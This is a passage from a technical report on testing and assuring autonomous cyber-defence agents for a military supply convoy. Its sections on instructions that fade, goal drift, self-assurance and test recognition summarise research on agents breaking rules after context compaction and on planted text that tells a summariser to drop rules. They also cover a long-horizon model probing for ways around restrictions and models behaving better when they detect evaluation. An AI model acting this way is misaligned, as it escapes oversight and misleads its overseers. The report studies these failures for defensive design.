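A drift detector compares recent measurements with reference measurements from testing and raises an alarm when they differ too much. It can measure the agent's inputs, such as radio traffic, or its outcomes, such as how many quarantined programs turn out to be healthy. Changes in inputs show up at once but may be harmless. Outcomes matter more, but they may be impossible to determine while the vehicle is out of contact. The reference should stay fixed during the mission so that an enemy cannot poison it.

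Small, lasting changes are hard to see in any single measurement. Suppose that the detector measures once an hour how far radio traffic lies above the reference, in standard deviations, and calls the result x. It could raise an alarm whenever x exceeds 3. If traffic then rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the alarm takes about 44 hours on average. A cumulative sum responds faster because it adds up small excesses:

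S = max(0, previous S + x − 0.5)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. The lasting rise adds about 0.5 to S each hour, so the alarm comes after roughly ten hours. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, seven healthy vehicles would produce about five false alarms in the month with this method, compared with about seven with the simple threshold.

An alarm does not show what caused it. *T1* (2026), which concerns training language-model agents for long tasks, describes a fault that caused 98.3% of attempts to summarise an agent's full history to fail. The agents kept only a fragment of that history, repeated finished work and took 30 turns on average instead of 22, while training appeared to continue normally. The extra turns were a clue, but useful additional work would also have produced them.

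The Vanderbilt University group that built the behaviour-tree agents also used its detectors for unfamiliar situations to study how its simulator differed from a more realistic test network, according to its report on SoS-VO, a security research website. The convoy's engineers could use similar detectors in camp to check before departure whether they already flag the vehicles as unfamiliar.

### Thirty false alarms

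Suppose another detector checks each agent once a minute. Over the mission it makes 7 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 302,400 checks. If a healthy agent sets off the alarm in 1 of every 10,000 checks, the convoy will have about 30 false alarms. With 14 real attacks in the month, about two in three alarms would be false even if the detector caught every attack.

The cost depends on what an alarm triggers:

| Response to each alarm | Cost of 30 false alarms |
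|---|---|
| A five-minute scan | 2.5 agent-hours |
| Reversible actions only, for one hour | 30 agent-hours, or 0.6% of the total |
| Fail-safe mode for 24 hours | 720 agent-hours, or 14% of the total |

With the last response, one of the seven vehicles would on average be without its full defence. Thirty entries into fail-safe mode would also break the requirement of less than one needless entry per vehicle. To meet that requirement, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below 1 in 43,200. If fail-safe mode also stops a vehicle on a narrow road, the vehicles behind it have to stop too.

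Engineers could require two alarms in a row before responding. If false alarms were independent, a healthy agent would then produce a double alarm only about 0.003 times per mission. But many false alarms have causes that last for several minutes, such as a burst of legitimate traffic. If half of them do, about 15 per mission will still trigger a response. The rule also slows the response to real faults. If a fault triggers an alarm on half of the checks, the first alarm comes after two minutes on average, but two in a row take six.

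A graded response is probably better. A single alarm could start a scan, and several within an hour could limit the agent to reversible actions. A mismatch between the agent's software and the approved version should still trigger fail-safe mode at once, because that comparison almost never gives a false alarm.

### Instructions that fade

Agents built on language models can also lose rules during a long run. The model can consider only a limited amount of text at a time, so the software around it replaces older text with a summary, a step developers call compaction. A rule stated only in the older text is lost unless every later summary repeats it.

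Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, asked agents to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. The agents' first summaries omitted an average of 0.9 of the three rules, their tenth 1.9 and their thirtieth 2.65, although the agents had instructions to keep such constraints. Part of the rise may reflect which models were still writing summaries late in a run, since Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

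More frequent compaction hardly changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An operator who watched only results would not have noticed that the rules were gone. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and agents, in which summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An order never to touch the steering software would be among the instructions most likely to be lost.

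An agent that loses a rule does not always break it. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first summary, so the lost rules cannot explain why it started. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the connection more directly. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, then a long stretch of routine work, and finally a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was visible, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of cases. The quality of the summary mattered more than which model read it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in one of 15 trials with its own summary and in eight of 15 with a summary by DeepSeek's model.

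An enemy can exploit this without access to the agent's software. Chen planted instructions in the data that agents read, telling the summariser to omit the rule. One model resisted a standard version of this attack completely but broke the rule 65% of the time after Chen optimised the text. Malware on a supply vehicle could write similar text into a log file.

Chen's remedy was to keep a protected copy of the rule, check it and restore it after every compaction. There were no violations in 189 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. A simple reminder was less effective in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). An agent told not to act without approval deleted email in none of 100 sessions before compaction, in 30 after it, and in 13 when the user repeated the instruction. The convoy should therefore also keep its most important rules in the runtime monitor.

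### Goals that drift

An agent can also drift from a goal that is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated share portfolio. In some runs the goal was to minimise carbon emissions, while news and emails put pressure on the agent to maximise profit. The researchers compared each run with one without that pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.2 for drift.

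All four models drifted to some degree over 20 runs per setting. After pursuing a temporary goal, they more often failed to sell unsuitable shares than bought new ones. A cyber-defence agent might similarly leave a firewall port open after it was no longer needed. A monitor that only blocks forbidden commands would miss this, so the deployment also needs a check that the agent carries out its duties.

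Those models are now old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, all of which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But several of them kept drifting when they took over a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already abandoned the goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The test used ten random seeds and a single inherited run, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Still, the result suggests that a fresh agent brought in as a repair may continue its compromised predecessor's mistakes if it begins by reading that agent's notes.

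Problems of this kind have also appeared outside experiments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have given up, and pre-deployment tests had not revealed this. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. It paused access, trained the model to retain instructions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since steps that look acceptable individually can lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

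OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But OpenAI gives no rates, and the safeguards' designers already knew these situations. It also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access, but that is a short time to find rare failures. A user can restart a session that the monitor halts by mistake, but a supply vehicle has no user on board to do this.

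### Whether an agent can vouch for itself

The NATO researchers hoped that agents would handle many changes themselves. Théron and Kott list "autonomous self-engineering and self-assurance" among twelve research challenges. By self-engineering they mean that an agent adapts its own code, algorithms or rules to new threats and conditions. They consider this necessary because agents will run for varying periods with unreliable links. They do not define self-assurance separately, but it could reasonably mean that an agent gathers evidence about its own condition, checks it against its requirements, and restricts itself or asks for help when it no longer meets them.

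Self-engineering conflicts with agent integrity. If the agent on the third vehicle rewrites its code on day 12, the new version is untested and no longer matches the approved measurements, so the agent loses its keys. A safer form would let the agent switch between a few versions that the authority has tested and signed, such as one for normal conditions, one for heavy jamming and one for a vehicle with a failed computer. Three versions would need about 1,200 test attacks instead of 400 to meet the first integrity requirement. Testers would also have to attack the switching mechanism, because malware could try to select the weakest version.

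Self-assurance is less dangerous, but the agent's own report is weak evidence. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal when asked at the end, so asking an uncompromised agent for its goal might reveal drift. But Menon and colleagues found models that identified the correct goal and still failed to pursue it. A compromised agent can falsely report that all is well. An agent that has lost a rule cannot check its behaviour against that rule, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect the errors in a summary from the summary alone.

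An independent component therefore has to make the comparison. It can be small, but it needs its own storage, its own clock and the power to reduce the agent's authority. It could compare the agent's rules and goals with a protected copy every minute, and compare the number of reports the agent sends with the number of incidents other systems record. At random times, it could test the agent with a stored case that has a known answer. These cases should arrive through the same channel as real observations, or a compromised agent could recognise them and behave well only during tests.

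Such a component can show that the agent has stopped working, lost its rules or failed to perform its duties, but not whether a difficult decision was wise. Kott and colleagues treat the formal control of deviations from goals as an open research problem. In the meantime, the agent's own reports can still be useful if they can only reduce its authority.

### Memory and logs that others can check

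To restore an agent's memory, technicians or the independent component need a copy from before the damage. Suppose the vehicle saves a signed copy every evening, malware plants a false record on day 9, and the detector raises the alarm on day 16. The last clean copy dates from day 8. A vehicle that keeps only the seven most recent copies has already overwritten it, so the convoy should keep all 30 if storage allows.

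Going back to day 8 also erases a week of genuine records. The agent might have no record that it quarantined a program on day 12, and might let that program run again. So it has to rebuild its list of current restrictions from the log before it resumes work.

That works only if nobody has altered the log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a hash that depends on everything before it, as the security chip's start-up measurements do. Changing entry 500 changes every later hash. Malware that controls the computer could recalculate those hashes, so the vehicle must regularly copy the latest one to a place the malware cannot reach, such as the chip's protected storage, another vehicle or headquarters. A hash is typically 32 bytes long and would fit into a position report.

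If the vehicle sends a copy every hour and malware takes control 20 minutes after the last one, the malware can rewrite the log entries from those 20 minutes without detection. Those entries may include evidence of the malware's arrival, so the vehicle should also send a copy immediately after every alarm. A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the earlier entries since the copy was sent, but a compromised agent can still write entries that are false from the start. The runtime monitor should therefore keep a separate log of the commands it receives and the sensor readings it relies on.

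### Authority that runs out

On the supply mission, permission for irreversible actions lapses after 72 hours unless headquarters renews it. Whether 72 hours is a sensible limit depends on how often the vehicles have contact. If each vehicle has a 70% chance of contact on any given day, independently of other days, there is a 44% chance that a particular vehicle will go three days in a row without contact at least once in a month. The chance of it going five days in a row without contact is about 4%.

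A five-day limit would therefore interrupt far fewer sound agents, but a compromised one could keep its most dangerous powers two days longer. Both percentages would be higher if jamming lasted for days at a time, because days without contact would then tend to be consecutive. The authority could also withdraw powers in steps, for example the power to delete files after three days and the power to restart the navigation computer after five.

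Renewal adds little protection if an officer approves all seven vehicles every morning out of habit. Before each renewal, headquarters should check a fresh attestation, the detector's alarms and any missing reports. The timer also has to run on hardware where malware cannot set it back, and each renewal needs a serial number, as a stop order does.

### Maintenance that affects other agents

Kott and colleagues also list the effect of one agent's maintenance on the others as a research problem. If a team meets the convoy on day 15 and replaces the agent on the third vehicle, the other six agents may reject the new agent's key, and their detectors may mistake its unfamiliar traffic for an intrusion. While the third vehicle's agent is offline, a decision that needs five of the seven votes can tolerate only one other silent agent instead of two.

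Headquarters should announce maintenance beforehand in a signed message that gives the time, the new key and the expected changes. The other agents can then ignore those changes but still raise the alarm about anything else. The team should work on one vehicle at a time.

Théron and Kott name maintenance staff and contractors as a possible route for an attack. One infected diagnostic computer could reach all seven vehicles in an afternoon. The team could connect the first vehicle, wait a day and check it before connecting the others, although the delay may be unacceptable on an exposed road. Using two diagnostic computers from separate sources would at least reduce how many vehicles one infection could reach.

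A repair can also change what is normal. If technicians fit a new radio, an authorized person has to approve a new reference for that vehicle's detector, or the detector will keep raising alarms about a healthy agent.

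## Testing the agent before deployment

The requirements for the supply mission call for hundreds of attacks and several month-long runs, which would cost too much to carry out entirely on moving vehicles. Testers therefore begin with cheap tests that they can repeat thousands of times and end with a few expensive ones under realistic conditions.

| Stage | Question it answers | What it cannot show | When to stop or go back |
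|---|---|---|---|
| Component checks | Does each part meet its specification? | Whether the parts work together | A forbidden command or a bad signature gets through |
| Simulation | Does the agent choose sensible responses in thousands of attacks? | Whether the real network behaves like the model | The agent does no better than a simple rule, or than doing nothing |
| Emulation (real software on virtual machines) | Can the agent read real alerts, and do its commands work? | Effects on steering, brakes and radio | Results fall well below simulation and nobody can explain why |
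| Hardware trials | Does the agent work with the vehicle's own computers and sensors? | What a skilled enemy could do to it | A command has a physical effect that nobody predicted |
| Attack by an independent team | Can skilled people defeat the agent? | That no other attack would work | The team succeeds more often than the requirement allows |
| Field trials with the unit | Can the people who will use the agent supervise and stop it? | Rare failures and a real enemy's methods | The unit fails to notice a faulty agent, or cannot stop it |

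What a repair changes determines how many test stages the agent must repeat. An agent with a new model has to return to simulation, because its decisions may change in any situation. Correcting a timeout in the radio software may require repeating only that software's component checks and the emulation runs that use the radio. If the agent keeps failing the same stage, the authority can reduce what the agent is allowed to do and test it in that smaller role.

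### How the simulators work

The best-known simulator for cyber-defence agents is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. The behaviour-tree experiments used the 13-machine network from one of its public competitions, CAGE Challenge 2. According to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), the network has three zones, for users, business servers and operations. A blue agent defends the network, a red agent attacks it and green agents imitate ordinary users. At each step an agent sees part of the network and picks an action, such as scanning or restoring a machine.

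*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) describes a simulator in which each computer is an object in a program rather than a real machine. Variables record the computer's state, and a successful attack changes some of them. This makes the simulator fast, but the blue agent has fewer actions than a human defender would.

Several later simulators are meant to correct CybORG's faults. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) compares the main simulators and collects advice from a workshop of 25 specialists. CybORG++ fixes errors in the CAGE 2 version of CybORG and adds a lighter version. Cyberwheel's developers first tried to extend CybORG but gave up, partly because its network layout was hard to change and it offered them no emulation. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that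 Cyberwheel uses the same configuration for simulation and for virtual machines, and bases the agent's observations on detector logs. Britain's PrimAITE simulates background users and military information needs, and its companion PalisAIDE runs on virtual machines and hardware.

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. First, the virtual network may differ from the real one, for example by having users who never make mistakes. Second, the learning task may misrepresent the defender's job, even on a perfect copy of the network. Some simulators directly show the agent that a machine is compromised, which no real sensor can do reliably. Many also make attacker and defender take turns, whereas malware on a supply vehicle can act while the agent is still running a scan.

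Simulation is still hard to avoid. In a Swedish study described below, the agents trained on 2 million steps. At the study's real-time pace of one step every 30 seconds, that would have taken almost two years on a real network.

### Results in simulation

Trained agents can do well in these simulators. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Hicks and colleagues (2022) used a controller to choose between agents that each specialised in one attacker, and the combination outperformed every specialist.

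Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) describes the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) as a four-year project ending in March 2025. The programme produced a wider range of results. In one of its projects, agents defending a simulated ship's propulsion and chilled-water controls found winning strategies more than 95% of the time, even when they saw only 75% of the alerts. In another, an agent in PrimAITE did better in about half of the cases than a set of rules written with an experienced human defender.

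ARCD researchers also tested whether agents could defend networks they had not trained on. Agents trained on a network of nine nodes won 93.5% of the time on a different nine-node network, compared with 94.4% for agents trained on that network. On a network of 50 nodes they won 88.4% of the time, although the researchers called that figure provisional. Most ARCD projects had used no more than five network layouts or attackers, and their agents tended to overfit, meaning they learned the details of those cases and did worse on others.

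These results justify moving an agent to the next stage, but they don't predict its success rate on a vehicle, because the simulators' designers also decided what the attackers could do.

### What happened on more realistic networks

AICAproto21, the early prototype of the NATO group's design, responded when alerted to an attack. That is a useful component check, but it cannot show how often the agent would respond correctly.

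ARCD went further and had a separate organisation evaluate the agents. According to QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, three other companies developed the agents, and QinetiQ evaluated them in PrimAITE and then moved the best one to PalisAIDE. The evaluators measured how far users of a military communication network could still complete their missions, comparing a network with no attack and no defender, a network under attack, and a defended network. They also ran the agent without an attack to see what harm the agent itself caused.

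QinetiQ publishes no scores in this account, but says that the move exposed differences in how the two environments were set up and that more varied training could make the agent more robust. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that the transfer had some success but took a great deal of engineering. Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2025), which led the development of the agents, claims the first demonstration of autonomous cyber defence on a representative military industrial control system. In an earlier ARCD trial on physical equipment that included a small robot, the agent blocked the attacker's connections much as a human defender might have. Both demonstrations show that such an agent can work on real equipment, but not how often it succeeds.

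The US research agency DARPA set up a similar programme, CASTLE. According to DARPA's *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments*, it aims to produce a toolkit that creates realistic networks and trains agents on them. Under the programme, Vanderbilt University built an emulated version of the CAGE 2 network and evaluated its behaviour-tree agents there. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status* describes the agent as robust to adaptive attacks, but this is the developers' own assessment. Attackers trained against two other defenders of the simulated network did far better than scripted attackers. An independent team should therefore attack the agent before anyone relies on the claim.

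The most informative published scores come from *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained agents in a simulator, then tested them on 37 virtual machines run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated attacker had two hours to break in while simulated users sent email and opened files. The agent could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. The scoring penalized the agent for each compromised machine and each machine it had disabled.

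The table gives the average cost of a two-hour run with users present, so lower numbers are better. One version of the attacker explored the network widely, while the other went straight for the payroll server.

| Defender | Exploring attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule: act on every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained agent | 14,270 | 13,205 |
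| Agent trained with some false and missing alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Against the direct attacker, every automated defender did worse than doing nothing. The trained agent limited the attacker's damage to 1,435, but it disabled so many machines that its own actions did 11,770 in damage, about four times what the attacker did when unopposed. False alerts caused most of the trouble. With users present, there was a 3.3% chance of a false alert for each kind of attack step at every time step, and the ordinary trained agent's training had included no false alerts.

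Training with false and missing alerts helped a lot, even at a training rate of only 1%. The defender trained this way was the only automated one to beat doing nothing, and only against the exploring attacker. Even that lead is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. With about seven or eight runs in each condition, the lead of 2,278 is only about 1.3 times its standard error.

The people did best overall, but there were only five of them, and the attack was slow enough for a person to follow. The ranking also depends on the scoring weights. The direct attacker's damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much before the better agent was worth switching on. For the supply vehicles, the authority should set such weights before the tests, or the supplier may be tempted to choose ones that favour its agent.

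Nyberg and colleagues found that earlier studies on emulated networks all used fewer than ten machines. Their network is larger, but it's still an office network with one brand of automated attacker. Someone would have to repeat the comparison on a vehicle's computers before applying the numbers to the convoy.

### Checking the test itself

A broken test can make an agent look excellent. In the Swedish experiment, the attacker malfunctioned for several rounds, and the researchers thought the defenders were blocking it. They discovered the fault when they ran the defender that does nothing and it scored suspiciously well. After that, they began each day by letting the attacker run unopposed.

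Other faults affected the agents. An early version of the command that isolated a machine also stopped that machine's alerts from reaching the agent. Some commands never ran because a message queue was full, but the system recorded them as successful. The simulated users turned machines back on after the agent had shut them down.

Similar mistakes are likely on a supply vehicle. If the agent isolates the radio computer, it may lose the link it needs to report what it has done. Testers should therefore check the effect of each command without relying on the agent's own reports. They should also run every scenario once with no defender and once with no attack.

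Automated attackers must also be checked when they move from simulation to a real network. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) explains that trained attack agents also overfit to their training environments and cannot simply be moved. Attack agents based on language models adapt more easily, but they can unpredictably refuse instructions and break off an attack halfway through. A defender that survives such an attacker may have done so only because the attacker was weak.

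### Testing functions in combination

An agent can pass separate tests of its decisions, learning and cooperation and still fail when it uses them together. The convoy's testers might choose three levels for each of five factors:

- **Authority:** advise only, reversible actions, or full authority
- **Learning:** none, recording only, or live learning that changes behaviour
- **Cooperation:** alone, warnings, or joint decisions
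- **Link:** steady, intermittent, or jammed
- **Threat:** none, scripted malware, or an adaptive attacker

That gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Pairwise selection instead picks a small set in which every level of each factor meets every level of every other factor at least once. There are ten pairs of factors with nine combinations each, so the set has to cover 90 pairs. One test covers ten of them, and these 11 tests cover them all:

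| Test | Authority | Learning | Cooperation | Link | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advise | None | Alone | Steady | None |
| 2 | Reversible | Record | Alone | Intermittent | Adaptive |
| 3 | Full | Record | Warnings | Steady | Scripted |
| 4 | Reversible | Live | Warnings | Intermittent | None |
| 5 | Advise | Record | Joint | Intermittent | Scripted |
| 6 | Reversible | None | Warnings | Jammed | Scripted |
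| 7 | Full | Live | Alone | Jammed | Scripted |
| 8 | Reversible | Live | Joint | Steady | Adaptive |
| 9 | Full | Record | Joint | Jammed | None |
| 10 | Advise | Live | Warnings | Jammed | Adaptive |
| 11 | Full | None | Joint | Intermittent | Adaptive |

Because an agent may behave differently each time, one run of each test is not enough. If a certain pair of settings causes a failure in 10% of runs, testers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At two hours per run, running 11 tests 29 times each would take about 27 days on one test network, while running all 243 that many times would take about 19 months.

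Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger known failures in several kinds of software. One or two conditions were enough for 97% of failures in medical devices, but for only about 70% in a web server. Those were conventional programs, so a learning agent may well have a larger share of failures that require three or more conditions.

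Pairwise tests can miss any fault that needs three settings at once. For example, the agent might treat an unanswered request as agreement, but only when the request concerns a malware pattern it learned during the mission. This fault appears only when live learning, joint decisions and a jammed link are combined. Each pair of these settings appears in at least one test in the table, but no test has all three. The 11 tests cover only 110 of the 270 possible triples. Covering every triple would take 33 tests, still far fewer than the 243 needed to cover every full combination.

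The table also omits the most dangerous case, in which an agent with full authority, live learning and joint decisions faces an adaptive attacker under jamming. Testers should add such cases by hand. They should also change settings during a run, since a link that fails halfway through a repair may cause different problems from one jammed from the start.

### Attackers who adapt

A scripted attack tests only whether the agent can handle that script. The independent team should have everything the requirement assumes the enemy has, including a copy of the agent's software, and enough time to practise against it. Hicks and colleagues recommend attackers that vary their behaviour, switch strategy and, where possible, learn alongside the defender. They also describe an earlier training environment, FARLAND, in which the attacker can manipulate what the defender observes. Such manipulation would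 be a useful test for the convoy, because a false observation could make the agent disable its own vehicle.

Adaptive attacks also change how a success rate should be interpreted. A team that first gets in on its 400th attempt has a success rate of 0.25%, but a real enemy would then repeat the attack that worked. Testers should therefore repeat any successful attack, perhaps 20 times. If it works 15 times, the authority should treat the risk as close to 75% until engineers fix the weakness.

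The team cannot easily tell when it has searched long enough. To estimate how many weaknesses remain, someone else can secretly plant ten known ones in the test version. If the team finds eight of them along with 12 genuine ones, a rough estimate of the genuine total is 12/0.8 = 15, so about three remain. This assumes that genuine weaknesses are no harder to find than planted ones, which is probably optimistic. The engineers must remove all ten planted weaknesses afterwards and confirm that the clean version passes.

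### Rare accidents

Some serious failures result from an unlucky sequence of events rather than a clever enemy. If a vehicle loses both navigation computers in 1 of every 10,000 simulated incidents, estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about a million ordinary runs.

Rare-event sampling finds such failures in fewer simulated runs. One method, splitting, divides the path to failure into steps: one computer develops a fault, the agent isolates the wrong one, the backup restarts too slowly, and the second computer fails. If the chance of reaching each step from the one before is about 10%, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The simulator saves the runs that reach one step and starts many new runs from there. With 3,600 runs for each step, or 14,400 in all, testers can estimate that probability with roughly the same precision as a million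 ordinary runs would give.

Testers can also make a fault more common and correct for the increase in the final estimate. If a sensor fails in 10% of test runs instead of 0.1%, each run with a failed sensor counts as one hundredth of a run.

Both methods depend on the simulator's probabilities and can miss a path to failure that nobody built into the model. They work much better for broken sensors and unlucky timing than for deliberate attacks, because an enemy who discovers a rare sequence will try to cause it every time.

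### Agents fitted to the test

If developers keep reusing a test, the agent gradually becomes fitted to it. Building many versions and submitting the one that scores best has the same effect. Suppose 20 versions would each defeat 90% of attacks in the long run. If each version faces 100 attacks, the luckiest will typically score about 95% or 96%. Evaluators should therefore retest the chosen version on attacks that were not used to choose it.

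The new cases also need to differ in kind from the training cases. One ARCD project used a language model to generate 80 networks, had security specialists check that they were realistic, and kept 20 out of training. Testing an agent on those 20 shows whether it can handle an unfamiliar layout. But all 80 networks came from the same source, so they may share peculiarities that a real military network lacks.

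Hicks and colleagues warn against relying on the average reward, because the agent was trained to maximise it. They recommend also measuring which machines the attacker reaches and where the agent acts, and repeating the training from different random starting points.

### Agents that recognise a test

Some current AI models can tell when they are being tested, and some behave better when they think they are. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both recognised tests more easily when the records showed a model acting as an agent.

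Recognising a test is a problem if it changes how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. It probably recognised tests more often than that, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Newer models may well recognise tests more often.

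A small network trained only to defend computers has no comparable concept of a test, but it can still learn to rely on features of the test environment, such as every machine having just restarted. If it does, its test results will not carry over to a vehicle that has been running for two weeks.

Testers can look for such cues by training a simple program to distinguish the agent's observations in tests from those in ordinary exercises. If the program is right 95% of the time, the agent could in principle make the same distinction, and the testers should find out which cues reveal the test. They can also insert attacks into long periods of routine work without warning. A capable model might still recognize the test, which is another reason to keep the most important limits in the runtime monitor.

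### Trials on vehicles and with the unit

Hardware trials should concentrate on what emulation leaves out. Testers can cover a wheel sensor with mud, drain the battery, and let the agent restart the navigation computer while the vehicle drives slowly round a closed track. They should measure how long each command takes on a hot, busy computer, because a stopping distance calculated from laboratory timings may be too short.

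The field trials should test the people as well as the agents. The unit that will run the convoy should operate it for several days with its own officers, radios and shift changes. During that time, the testers can replace one agent with a version that misses most attacks but keeps sending reassuring reports. If nobody notices, the unit needs a better way to check the reports, and more training may not be enough. The testers should also send false alarms to find out whether the officers switch off a sound agent.

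The trial can check procedures that no simulator covers well. For instance, an agent may ask for permission to replace the steering software at three in the morning, when the only officer with a key is asleep. If the unit misses the response deadline in four of ten such cases, the authority can change the duty roster or the deadline before it deploys the agent. However, a few days of trials, like a clean service record, provide little evidence about rare failures because the sample is too small.

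### Testing what the agent knows

The NATO group also asked whether verification applies to an agent's knowledge as well as its code. It should, because correct code can act on wrong knowledge. The agent Kott and colleagues describe stores models of the world's current state, its history and how it changes. On a supply vehicle, these might include a list of legitimate programs and an estimate of how long each computer takes to restart.

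The Swedish experiment had a fault of this kind. The agent used a table to match alerts to attack steps, but because of a mistake, no alert matched the step for connections to other parts of the network. The agent missed every such connection during the evaluation, although the code that used the table worked.

Testers can verify some of the agent's knowledge much as they verify code. They can check that every entry has an approved source, that no two entries contradict each other, and that each program on the vehicle is listed. They can also delete or alter an entry and see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests do not cover that entry.

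Validation checks whether an entry is true, which requires someone to compare it with the vehicle. If the list has 2,000 entries and testers find no errors in a random sample of 300, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. That could still leave nearly 20 wrong entries, and one of them might identify the steering program as malware. The testers should therefore check every entry that concerns steering, brakes, navigation or radio, and sample only the rest.

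Some of the agent's knowledge is correct when it is deployed but wrong a week later, such as a list of programs that a repair has since changed. Each such entry needs a date and a rule for what the agent does when the entry is too old. Knowledge that a neural network learned in training is harder to check because there is no entry to read. Testers can prove narrow properties of a small network, but otherwise they can only infer what a network has learned from the agent's behaviour.

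## Judging the evidence and deciding on deployment

After the last field trial, someone has to decide whether the seven agents may leave with the convoy. The evidence includes attack results, proofs, month-long runs and the unit's own experience, each relevant to only part of the decision. An assurance case is a structured written argument that uses this evidence to support a claim that the agent is fit for a stated use.

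In the argument, the writers divide that main claim into smaller ones and explain why these together are enough to support it. They give evidence for each of the smallest claims. They also list their assumptions, which they accept without evidence, and their doubts, which are known reasons a claim might be false. A doubt stays on record until someone removes it or the authority accepts it in writing.

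### A case for the seven vehicles

The main claim might be that one signed version of the agent is fit to defend seven supply vehicles on a 30-day mission under stated conditions. These conditions are a named route, specified vehicle equipment, the attacker described in the first integrity requirement, and at most one compromised agent. "Fit" means the agent meets the thresholds the authority set before the tests.

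| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeover:** attackers succeed in at most 0.75% of attempts | 400 varied attacks, no success | The enemy has not stolen a key | A new technique might work on all seven vehicles |
| **Steering:** the agent cannot change steering or braking software while the vehicle is moving | Check of every path through the command checker; inspection for other routes to the software | The wheel sensor reads zero only when the vehicle is stationary | The inspection may have missed a route |
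| **Defence:** the agent deals with at least 90% of attacks in 30 minutes | 61 varied attacks, two failures | The test malware resembles the enemy's | Most of the attacks were simulated |
| **Learning:** lessons cannot change the rules of engagement | Proof that the learning software cannot write to them | The operating system enforces file permissions | A false lesson may still mislead the agent within its rules |
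| **Cooperation:** a compromised agent gets another to act irreversibly in at most 1% of attempts | 300 varied attempts, no success | At most one agent is compromised | All seven agents share the same software |
| **Endurance:** the other claims still hold on day 30 | Seven 30-day runs on mission computers | Sensors and clocks stay accurate | The runs took place indoors |

The claim that the agent can change the steering software only when the vehicle is stationary shows how an argument can be traced to individual pieces of evidence. Engineers inspected the file permissions and reported that the agent can make the change only through the checker. The check of every path showed that the checker refuses the change unless the speed reading is zero. The claim also depends on the reading being zero only when the vehicle is stationary, and the case contains no evidence for this.

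The main claim depends on all six smaller claims being true. If a reviewer judges each one 95% likely and treats them as independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Such figures are useful as a warning but not as a pass mark. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) showed that published methods for calculating this confidence can give implausible results.

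### Attacking the case

Suppose a reviewer asks what supports the assumption about the wheel sensor. The supplier provides a data sheet for a clean sensor. The month-long runs gave the checker simulated speeds, so they did not test the sensor. The reviewer asks for a trial on a muddy track, where a clogged sensor reads zero while the vehicle moves at walking pace.

The steering claim is now false, so the endurance claim and the main claim no longer hold. The results for takeover, learning and cooperation still hold because they don't depend on the speed reading. The check of every path is also still correct, since the checker does what its designers intended with the reading it gets. All seven vehicles will drive through the same mud, so the fault could affect the whole convoy on the same afternoon.

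The authority can order a repair. Engineers could add a second sensor that measures speed in a different way, and the checker would then permit a change only if both readings were zero. The engineers would have to check every path again, repeat the track trial and attack the new sensor's connection. That might take three weeks.

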